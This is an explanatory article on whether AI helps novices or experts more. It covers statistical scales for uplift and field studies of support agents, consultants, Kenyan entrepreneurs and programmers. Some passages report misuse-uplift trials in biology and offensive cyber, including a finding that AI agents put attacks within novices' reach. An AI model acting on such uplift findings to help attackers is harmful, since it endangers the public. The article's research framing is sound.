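# Does AI help novices or experts more? How measured uplift varies with the user's expertise

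## Measuring uplift and comparing it across skill levels

Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with access to an AI system and how well similar people do it without AI. Researchers who study work measure it to find out whether AI makes employees more productive, while those who study misuse want to know whether AI makes attackers more capable. Both groups also need to know who benefits, because a model may help beginners a great deal and specialists hardly at all, or the reverse.

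When AI turns beginners into competent workers, more people can do the job and specialist training becomes somewhat less scarce. When it makes specialists faster or lets them attempt harder problems, the best work improves and beginners may fall further behind. For harmful tasks, helping beginners creates many new attackers of modest ability, while helping specialists makes a few existing attackers more dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Whoever writes a threshold has to decide which actor tier (a class of potential attacker, defined by skill and resources) it should guard against.

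### Control groups and skill levels

The word "uplift" implies improvement, but measured uplift can be zero or negative. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the common label "human uplift study" a misnomer.

Measured uplift depends on the control group, the participants who do the same task without AI. In safety research they usually have ordinary internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk. Uplift in such a study is therefore what AI adds to a search engine, and it would probably be larger against a control group with no internet. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about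 programming, noting that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants.

Keeping AI away from the control group has become difficult, and any AI help the group gets tends to shrink the measured uplift. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of biology novices, Zhang, Knight and colleagues had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary.

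Baseline expertise is what a person can do in the domain before AI enters, as judged by training, experience or a pre-test. Three levels cover most of the evidence:

- A novice has little or no training in the domain.
- A technical non-specialist has relevant general training, such as a science degree or a job in IT, but none in the specific task.
- An expert has professional training and practice in the specific task.

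Studies define these skill levels differently, so two studies of "novices" may have tested quite different people. Zhang and colleagues counted as novices anyone with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Their novices included ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. Many of those 47 would fit the middle category better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four bands of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

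Skill with AI is separate from skill in the domain, so a philosophy graduate can be better with a chatbot than a virologist. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. If a study's novices are experienced AI users and its experts are professionals who have had little time to learn AI, it could mistake an effect of AI skill for an effect of domain skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both skills at the start of a study, and describes them as the strongest expected influences on how much AI helps.

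### What a randomised trial isolates

Suppose a firm lets its staff choose whether to use an AI tool, and those who use it do better work than those who don't. The tool may have helped, or the more skilled and motivated staff may have chosen to use it. A randomised trial rules out the second explanation by assigning access to AI at random. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in access, so the gap between their average results estimates the average effect of that access.

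To compare uplift across skill levels, researchers first measure baseline expertise, then randomly assign participants within each level to work with or without AI. The uplift for novices is the difference in results between novices with AI and novices without it, and the uplift for experts is calculated the same way. Comparing the two uplifts requires far more participants than estimating the overall average.

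Randomised studies still have limitations. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so part of the effect may come from what they expect of it. Misuse researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so they study students and professionals, whose motives differ. Each result is also specific to the model, population and task studied, and to the time of the study.

A trial with only novices cannot show what AI would have done for experts, whose uplift might be larger, smaller or negative. Adding expert scores does not solve this unless some of the experts also had AI. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks where they had expert scores, but those experts worked with the internet and no AI. This shows that an assisted novice can sometimes beat an unassisted expert, which is important for judging whether scarce expertise is still a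 barrier to misuse. It does not show whether the gap between novices and experts closes when both have AI.

Not everyone thinks uplift studies should aim for a number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to design such a study and concludes that formal hypothesis testing made little sense for the purpose. It favors a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Such a description can show why a novice got stuck or succeeded, which a success rate cannot. But it is a weak basis for saying that one group gained more than another, which is the point in dispute when studies of different skill levels seem to conflict.

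### One result, four measures

Even a perfect trial leaves a choice of how to calculate uplift. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each of four groups, 5 novices and 60 experts complete the task without AI, while 20 novices and 85 experts complete it with AI.

| | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 5% | 60% | |
| Success with AI | 20% | 85% | |
| Point gain | 15 points | 25 points | Experts |
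| Ratio gain | 4 times | 1.42 times | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 4.75 | 3.78 | Novices |
| Failures removed | 16% | 63% | Experts |

The point gain is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, which is 15 points for novices (20 − 5) and 25 for experts (85 − 60). The ratio gain divides the first rate by the second, giving 4 for novices and about 1.4 for experts. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so the novices' odds rise 4.75-fold, from 5/95 (about 0.053) to 20/80 (0.25), and the experts' odds rise 3.78-fold, from 60/40 to 85/15. Failures removed is the percentage drop in the number of people who don't finish. Out of every 100 people in each group, AI reduces failures from 95 to 80 among novices, a 16% reduction, and from 40 to 15 among experts, a 63% reduction.

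All four figures are correct, and they split evenly on who gained more. The question has no answer until someone names the scale.

The score experts would have needed to match the novices' uplift depends on the measure. They would have needed 75% for an equal point gain, 66% for an equal proportional cut in failures, and 88% for an equal odds ratio. An equal ratio gain is impossible, since four times the experts' unaided score of 60% is 240%. Their actual score with AI, 85%, is above the first two targets and below the third.

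Medical statisticians met this difficulty long before AI trials. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, analyzed a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip dysplasia, a malformation of the joint. Among infants under strong suspicion, 97% of those not scanned were treated, compared with 68% of those scanned. Among those under moderate suspicion, the figures were 32% and 28%. The scan's effect did not differ between the groups by more than chance could explain when measured as a ratio of treatment rates, but it differed strongly when measured in percentage points, in odds, or as a ratio of the rates of avoiding treatment. White and Elbourne traced the disagreement to the wide gap between the groups' starting rates, and we would expect a wide gap between novices and experts too.

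They advise choosing the measure before seeing the data, and picking the one most likely to be equal across groups. That requires some view of how the treatment works. If a chatbot could turn the same share of failed attempts into successes for novices and experts, the share of failures removed would be the natural measure. If novices fail for deeper reasons than experts do, which advice cannot fix, a different measure would be better. *Effect modification and interaction*, guidance from the European pharmacoepidemiology network ENCePP, recommends reporting effects in enough detail for readers to compare groups on either an additive or a multiplicative scale. For an AI trial that counts successes, it would be enough to report the success rates of novices and experts, each with and without AI.

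Uplift will almost always differ between skill levels on some scale. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, when a treatment and a group characteristic both influence the outcome, the size of the effect must vary between groups on at least one of those two scales. Expertise influences success, so if AI does too, a report that uplift "depends on skill" on one chosen scale is weak evidence, and a change of direction is much stronger. White and Elbourne note that switching measures can usually remove a difference in the size of an effect, but never a difference in direction, where the treatment helps one group and harms the other. If AI helps novices and makes experts worse, all four measures will show it.

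Headline results do not always make clear which scale they use. Zhang and colleagues state that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but they label the interval around that figure an odds-ratio interval. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.5, so 4.16 fits the ratio of the odds better than the ratio of the accuracies.

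The best measure depends on the decision. For someone counting extra successes, it is the point gain multiplied by the number of people who will try. In the invented trial, AI would produce 150 more successes among 1,000 novices and 25 more among 100 experts, even though the experts gained more points. Someone who depends on a specialist not failing will care about the reduction in failures. The choice of measure also matters for time savings. A novice who goes from ten hours to five saves more hours than an expert who goes from two hours to half an hour, but the expert becomes four times as fast and the novice only twice as fast.

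### Ceilings and floors

The difficulty of the test also affects which group appears to gain more. In the invented trial, the experts start with a 60% success rate, so they can gain at most 40 points. That is a 1.67-fold rise, so no model could have given them a fourfold one. The novices start at 5%, so they can gain up to 95 points, a twentyfold rise.

Changing the difficulty of the task can change which group AI appears to help more, even with the same model and the same people. On an easier task, novices might go from 40% to 70% and experts from 97% to 99%. The experts have little room to improve, so AI appears to help mainly novices. This is a ceiling effect. On a much harder task, experts might go from 10% to 30% while no novice succeeds with or without AI. AI then appears to help only experts, because the task is too hard to show any help the novices got. This is a floor effect.

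When a group's success rate is low, a large ratio may also depend heavily on a few people's results. The fourfold gain in the invented trial rests on 5 successes among 100 unassisted novices. If chance had produced 2 successes instead, the ratio would have been 10, and with 8 it would have been 2.5. The gain in percentage points would have varied only between 12 and 18.

Floor effects are common in trials relevant to misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with the internet alone. AI could have been useless, or it could have helped people make progress without getting them to the end. Exploratory analyses suggest the latter, since novices with AI got further through the steps. Scoring intermediate steps is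 a sensible way to detect differences when few people finish, though partial progress is not equivalent to finishing.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, met the same obstacle at RAND, an American research organisation. Nearly all their participants failed the harder attack exercises, with or without AI, so those exercises could show little about who gains from it. Such a floor also depends on the AI available at the time, and this trial used chatbots and models from 2025. A follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, studied agents, which use tools to carry out tasks themselves, whereas chatbots only advise. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without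 special expertise.

### Levelling and amplifying

Researchers call AI skill-levelling when it narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers, and skill-amplifying when it widens that gap. Which label applies also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the invented trial, AI increases the experts' lead from 55 to 65 percentage points, which makes it skill-amplifying. But it reduces the ratio of the experts' success rate to the novices' from 12 to 4.25, which makes it skill-levelling.

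Aguirre and colleagues use "uplift" to mean a difference in points. On their easiest exercise, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants. They consider this limited evidence because most of their estimates were not statistically significant.

The gap between novices and experts can narrow for reasons that have little to do with novices becoming more capable. Experts may get worse because they trust a poor answer. People who score badly on a pre-test also tend to score nearer the average the next time, with or without AI. A test taken with the tool switched on does not show that anyone has learned the task, so the old gap may return when people work without it. A narrower gap also doesn't mean that novices are competent, since four out of five of the invented novices still fail after their success rate quadruples.

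## Customer support agents with an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports one of the best-known examples of skill-levelling, from technical support. It analysed data from 5,172 human customer support agents at a company introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues per hour on average. The least skilled gained the most, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

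Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. The paper describes the underlying model only as a recent version of OpenAI's GPT, but the dates suggest it was GPT-3. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

### A staggered introduction

The employer was a large software company that served small American businesses. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, and they answered typed questions about topics like payroll, taxes and account access. The assistant followed each conversation and offered draft replies and links to the company's technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore these suggestions.

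Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly for practical reasons. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. The share of the average team with access rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

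Because workers got the assistant at different times, researchers can estimate its causal effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a worker resolves 2.0 issues an hour in November, gets the assistant, and resolves 2.5 in December. Some of that rise may come from easier questions or another month of practice. If similar colleagues who are still waiting for the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same period, the estimated effect is 0.3, the worker's rise of 0.5 minus the colleagues' rise of 0.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all workers and months, adjusting for each person's usual output, the calendar month and time in the job. They found a gain of 0.30 issues per hour.

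The method assumes that workers with the assistant would otherwise have followed the same trend as those without it. Random assignment would have made that likely, but managers decided who went first. If they favoured people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. Repeating the analysis with the date when a worker's team first got access, which depends less on the individual, gave a larger gain of 0.55. A small randomised pilot from August 2020 gave a gain of 0.20, but its control group could not be identified, so this figure compares the 22 workers who received the assistant with other colleagues who had not. Alternative statistical methods for staggered rollouts gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58, or roughly 11% to 29%. The evidence that the assistant helped is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it helped by 15%.

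### Gains by skill and by time in the job

The study measured skill by comparing workers with others at the same employer, since many worked for contractors. Each month it ranked everyone on speed, share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the three ranks. It then averaged the result over three months and divided workers into fifths by their position just before they got the assistant. "Skill" here means recent performance relative to colleagues, regardless of qualifications. A separate analysis grouped workers by time in the job.

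| Skill before the assistant | Extra issues resolved per hour | Time in the job before the assistant | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the gain for the most skilled fifth was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the gap between them narrowed both as a difference and as a ratio. The three middle fifths gained about the same amount, so the benefit did not shrink steadily as skill rose.

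The top group's result was roughly zero because these workers handled slightly more chats per hour but resolved a slightly smaller share of them. Their customers were also slightly less satisfied. Across all workers, chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and neither the share resolved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

Some of the levelling could be due to luck, since low scorers tend to move back towards the average anyway. To check this, the paper plots the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time. Output rose in all three after the assistant arrived, whereas a simple return to the average would have lowered the top third's output. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although it could still have inflated the gain of the lowest fifth.

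The results by tenure avoid this problem, because luck cannot affect how long someone has been in the job. But unlike the main analysis, the tenure analysis does not adjust for growing experience, so some of the newcomers' 0.71 gain may be ordinary learning. Comparing workers with the same time in the job helps separate the assistant's effect from that learning. Workers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that workers who never had it took eight to ten months to reach.

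Older accounts of the study give slightly lower figures because Brynjolfsson and colleagues later changed how they calculated the gains. In their 2023 working paper, they reported gains of 14% overall and 34% for the least skilled. They estimated the same overall gain in both versions, 0.30 issues per hour. In the working paper they divided it by the average for the whole sample, 2.18, which gives 13.8%. They later divided it by the average before the assistant arrived, 1.97, which gives 15.2%. For the least skilled, they first estimated the change in the logarithm of output, and a rise of 0.29 on that scale is about 34%. In the later version they measured the change in issues per hour directly and found a gain of 36%.

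### How the best workers' practice might spread

Good support workers know things they would struggle to write down as rules. For example, they often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but avoids time spent on the wrong one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant learned habits like this from the best workers and passed them on to everyone else.

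The firm that built the assistant trained it on the company's past customer chats, labelled with whether the worker had resolved the problem, how long it took, and whether the employer considered the worker a top performer. The model could learn which replies tended to lead to a good result, and it suggested similar replies in new conversations. A newcomer who did not know what to ask next would see something like the question an experienced colleague would have asked. Top performers had little to gain because the suggestions resembled what they were going to write anyway, and they could do worse if they accepted an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply.

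If this account is right, workers who follow more of the suggestions should benefit more. Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average. The fifth who followed the fewest in their first month gained 0.21 issues per hour, and the fifth who followed the most gained 0.43. However, workers chose how much to follow, so those with the most to gain may have followed more. *Generative AI at Work* notes that workers who were reluctant at first came to follow more suggestions over time, presumably because they found them useful. But top performers also followed more over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped, so growing use doesn't prove that the suggestions help.

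With the assistant, low-skilled workers should also start to write more like high-skilled ones. "Generative AI at Work" scores the similarity of their messages from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same in meaning). The similarity between the top and bottom fifths of workers was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That is a fairly large change, since top performers' own messages from before and after the assistant had a similarity of only 0.67. The bottom group's writing changed more than the top group's, which suggests that the two groups became more similar mostly because the weaker workers changed how they wrote. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also have changed the wording.

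The time saved also depended on how common the topic was. Chats became about 10% shorter for the most routine topics, 14% shorter for moderately rare ones and 11% shorter for the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle routine questions, and the model's training data had few examples of the rarest. Among equally common topics, chats became 15% shorter on those the worker had handled least often and 10% shorter on those they had handled most often. So the assistant helped most when its training data had plenty of relevant examples and the worker had little experience with the topic.

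### What happened when the assistant went down

Agents who worked faster with the assistant may have learned from it or merely copied from it. The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours, including once in September 2020 when an engineer's load test crashed it. To distinguish learning from copying, the study compared how long chats took during the larger outages with how long the same workers' chats took before they had the assistant.

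Workers who lost the assistant after one month of use were not much faster than they had been before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of its suggestions from the start, but not among those who had followed few. We would expect this if workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

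This evidence is limited because outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the estimates are noisy. The estimated drop in chat length was larger during outages (15% to 25%) than in normal periods (10% to 15%), possibly because customers brought different problems at those times. The data include the length of these chats but not whether each one ended in a solution. The results are also split by how closely workers followed suggestions, not by skill, so they do not show that the weakest workers learned the most.

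None of these tests isolates the top performers' contribution. The assistant also improved workers' English, more in the Philippines than in the United States, and a language model could probably do that without training on top performers' chats. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare this assistant with one trained without the top performers' examples.

### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

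*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, apparently from around the end of 2023. Alibaba's support workers handle several short chats at once, mostly about returns, refunds and deliveries. The company gave one group an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

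On average, workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better customer ratings. But customers were just as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant didn't help workers solve more problems. When workers were divided into fifths by their earlier customer ratings, lower-rated workers gained the most, while the top fifth received worse ratings and had more customers return with unresolved problems. Workers in each fifth were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so a natural return to average ratings would affect both groups equally and cannot explain the top fifth's decline.

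The gap at Alibaba therefore narrowed both because weaker workers improved and because the best workers got worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had suggested that top performers might be distracted by suggestions or accept them to save effort. Saving effort seems an unlikely explanation at Alibaba, where the top workers used the assistant less than others did, followed it less closely and were more sceptical of it in a survey. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. When they used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of the current one.

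### How far the result carries over

Support work suited this kind of assistant well. A 40-minute chat is short compared with a research project, and much of the work repeats. Two topics made up half of the chats in the American company's data, and 16 topics made up more than 90%. The products and questions were fairly stable, so past answers stayed useful. The company also had a large archive of conversations that recorded which ones had ended well, a more complete record of success and failure than most other tasks leave.

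The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too few relevant examples. This would have spared inexperienced workers some of the bad advice that a general chatbot can give on an unfamiliar problem. Bad advice of that kind made consultants using GPT-4 do worse on one task.

The range of skill was also narrow. The newest workers were employees in training, and the company considered anyone with more than six months in the job "very experienced". We can learn little about the gap between a member of the public and a specialist with a doctorate by comparing a new hire with someone who has a year's practice.

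These differences matter for misuse because someone attempting a biological or cyber task with a general chatbot would not normally have an assistant trained on thousands of labelled attempts by the best practitioners. A general model may still have learned expert practice from published text, but the support studies cannot show how much of this a novice would get from it, or whether the novice could act on it.

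Newer models could also change the result for experts. An assistant that imitates the best workers can bring others closer to their level, but the best workers have little to learn from it. A model that could solve problems they cannot might help them too. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so we can't tell from them whether top support workers would still gain so little today.

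## Consultants and small-business owners with GPT-4

Two field experiments from 2023 tested GPT-4 on more varied business work than customer support, where most questions are familiar. Among management consultants, the weaker half improved more than the stronger half. Among small-business owners in Kenya, the weaker half did worse with AI, while the stronger half probably did better. One likely reason for the difference is that the consultants could hand in what the model wrote, whereas the business owners had to decide which of its suggestions to act on.

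### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1% of its applicants. All were early in their consulting careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. Even the weaker consultants were trained professionals, so the experiment compares stronger and weaker members of an elite group and includes no novices.

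The researchers registered the design, outcomes and main analyses in advance, and randomly assigned the consultants to one of two sets of tasks. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI, similar to the work that followed. About a third then continued without AI, a third got GPT-4, and a third got GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants' performance counted towards bonuses.

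One group of 385 consultants worked on tasks that GPT-4 handled well. They planned the launch of a new drink as a baseline, then worked through 18 tasks about a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The researchers designed the other 373 consultants' task, a case about a company's brands, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

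| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 completed more of the shoe tasks, wrote better answers and reached the last question about a quarter sooner. Fluent prose might have misled the business students who graded the answers, so the researchers also hired graders with experience in footwear design. These graders found an even larger improvement.

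### How much each half gained

The researchers split the consultants with AI into a lower and an upper half by their baseline scores. The 2023 working paper reported gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half, according to *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a later paper on how people work with AI. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, but that can't explain a difference this large, because the upper half would have had to start with scores 2.5 times as high.

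However, these gains are measured against the consultants' own earlier scores on the drinks task, not against the shoe-task scores of similar consultants who had no AI. They therefore include any difference in difficulty between the two tasks, as well as the tendency of low scorers to score closer to the average the next time.

Scores were more spread out among consultants who used GPT-4 than in the randomised control group, which worked without AI. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and prompting advice. The spread should have narrowed if AI had mainly lifted weaker consultants to the level of stronger ones. Weaker consultants may still have caught up, but if so, new differences appeared at the same time, perhaps because some people used the model better than others.

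### A task on which AI misled its users

The second group had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues pretested the case several times to make sure GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion unless the user guided it.

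Without AI, 84% of the consultants got the right answer, compared with about 65% averaged across the two groups with AI. The paper's abstract describes this 19-point drop as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%, and the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from 16% to 35%. Consultants given prompting advice did worst, although chance alone could produce a gap that large between the two AI groups about 8% of the time.

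Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the recommendations from consultants with AI as more coherent, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. A manager who relied on the quality of the argument would have had more trouble spotting a wrong one.

The results do not show whether AI hurt skilled consultants less than others. Consultants who had solved the baseline case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, and those who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to. But these figures combine consultants with and without AI. Suppose AI cut the success rate of skilled consultants from 90% to 71% and that of less skilled ones from 79% to 60%. The skilled group would be 11 points ahead both with and without AI, even though AI lowered each group's rate by the same 19 points. Researchers would need to compare the fall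 in the two groups, but the paper's main analysis estimates a single fall for everyone.

Professional skill did not always protect people from being misled by AI. The control group shows that most of these consultants could solve the case unaided, so at least 19 in every 100 must have got it wrong with AI when they would have got it right without it. They were doing a familiar kind of work and were free to ignore the model.

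Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is unreliable. The brand case is a single task that the researchers chose because the model failed at it, so it shows how badly AI can mislead professionals but not how often they will meet such a task.

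### Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners who sold things like food, clothing and farm produce. Their average age was 26, about half had completed college, and just over a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers gave a random half a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half business training guides from the International Labour Organization.

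The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions and offered more detail on any of them. The researchers warned users that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. Through November 2023, the researchers surveyed both groups about their revenue and profits.

Before the owners got the adviser, the researchers also sorted them into low and high performers by revenue and profit. These measure skill less precisely than a test would, since a skilled owner's shop can still do badly because of its location or a lack of money.

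On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But low performers who had it did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it, while high performers may have done over 15% better, according to the abstract of the published version. The benefit to high performers is less certain than the harm to low performers, because chance would produce a benefit that large about 7% of the time even if the adviser had no effect on them. The difference between the two groups is well supported. As in the Alibaba experiment, each group had its own controls, so a drift back towards the average can't explain the difference. Because the estimated effect is negative for low performers and positive for high performers, AI looks skill-amplifying here on any scale.

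### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues first checked whether the high performers had used the adviser better, and found little sign that they had. The typical low performer sent nine messages and the typical high performer sent eight. The two groups' questions were similar in length and topic, and the typical user in each group received 15 pieces of advice.

The two groups differed more in the changes they then made to their businesses. Among low performers without the adviser, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes. The adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. It did not raise the share among high performers, who instead described their changes more specifically. One used the adviser to plan for power cuts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafé, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses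 It Most*.

The researchers conclude that high performers were better at choosing and carrying out advice that suited their business. Low performers more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices, which can reduce income without fixing the underlying problem. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access".

Among owners without the adviser, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of low performers. With the adviser, about 53% of low performers did, so they became more like successful owners on this measure but still did worse, which complicates the account above. Discounts may help shops with healthy margins and hurt those without them. If so, some low performers may have misjudged what their business could afford, while others may have had no good options. The experiment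 cannot show whether poor judgment or a weak business was responsible.

In a February 2024 version of the paper, the researchers suggested that outcomes differed because low performers had asked for help with harder problems. They later found that the questions were similar, so the reason for the difference is less well established than the difference itself.

### Handing in text and choosing advice

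When someone hands in what a model wrote, its quality depends mostly on the model. If a weak and a strong consultant both submit a press release written by GPT-4, they will get about the same grade, and the weak one will have gained more. Submitting the model's text seems to be common. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that many users pasted in the AI's response, and that gains are most consistent on clearly structured tasks.

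A business owner has to pick one of the AI's suggestions, adapt it to her shop, pay for it and carry it out, so two owners with the same list can get opposite results. Similarly, the consultants working on the brand case had to recognise that the model's recommendation was wrong. In both situations the user's judgment affects the outcome, and using AI can leave people worse off than not using it.

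The two experiments also measured success differently. In the consulting experiment, graders scored written answers, while in Kenya researchers tracked revenue and profit over several months. A grader might well have given a high mark to a clear, well-argued plan for discounts that would have lost money in a real shop. Some of the levelling in the consulting experiment may therefore reflect how convincing the written answers were.

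The experiments differ in many other ways, including the country, the participants' training and the length of the study. The need to choose among suggestions could explain both results, but neither experiment isolates it. A direct test would give similar people the same AI output and have some submit it while others choose what to act on.

### Newer studies

Both experiments used GPT-4 as it was in 2023. A current model might well find the details in the interviews that GPT-4 missed. It might also give business owners fewer bad suggestions, but it would still have only the information they provided. The Kenyan owners' questions averaged about 14 words, even though the researchers had advised them to describe their situation in detail.

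More recent research also finds levelling when people use AI for a set task. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it, a reduction of about three-quarters. This is stronger evidence of levelling than the before-and-after comparison at BCG, because both education groups included people without AI.

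Participants then did a follow-up task without AI. The less educated group kept part of its gain, but a sizable gap between the groups returned. On the first task, heavy users of the assistant had done well regardless of their own effort. On the follow-up, heavy use was associated with much better results only among those who had also worked hard on the first task. We would expect this if people can hand in AI's work without learning much from it.

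The evidence on businesses is less consistent. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, found little evidence that AI's effect on sales depended on the seller's size or experience. If anything, smaller and newer sellers tended to gain more. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes a study in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially people without management experience or advanced business education. This could be true even if inexperienced owners later choose the wrong advice, because starting a business is different from running it well.

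Skill in using AI may matter more than existing knowledge for some tasks. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from AI. People who were good at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them benefited, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The researchers could not assign this skill at random, so something else, such as effort, may partly explain the difference.

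Anand and Idan also found that giving people conceptual maps of the subject made their results less unequal. At BCG, consultants given prompting advice wrote better shoe plans, with less variation in quality, than those given GPT-4 alone. But on the brand case, consultants given this advice got the most wrong answers, so teaching people to prompt a model does not necessarily teach them to check its output.

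## Software developers, junior and senior

Programming falls between handing in text a model wrote and choosing which of its advice to act on. A developer can submit code a model wrote, but the code has to run, fit into an existing program and satisfy the colleagues who maintain it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that junior developers appear to benefit more from AI. The findings for senior developers conflict. Some studies report smaller gains, others report no significant effect or lower productivity, and one suggests that only experienced developers benefit.

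The tools have also changed. Early assistants worked as autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines while the developer typed. Newer coding agents take an instruction, then edit files and run commands themselves.

### Coding agents and seniority

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of people who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to Cursor, which has an interest in the result, junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. Companies merged 39% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) into their programs after the agent became the default. The trade publication LeadDev reports that more experienced developers also asked the agent for explanations and plans more often.

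Senior developers may accept more of the agent's code because they give it clearer instructions or can tell sooner that the code is sound. But higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean greater uplift, since a developer can accept a lot of code without finishing more work.

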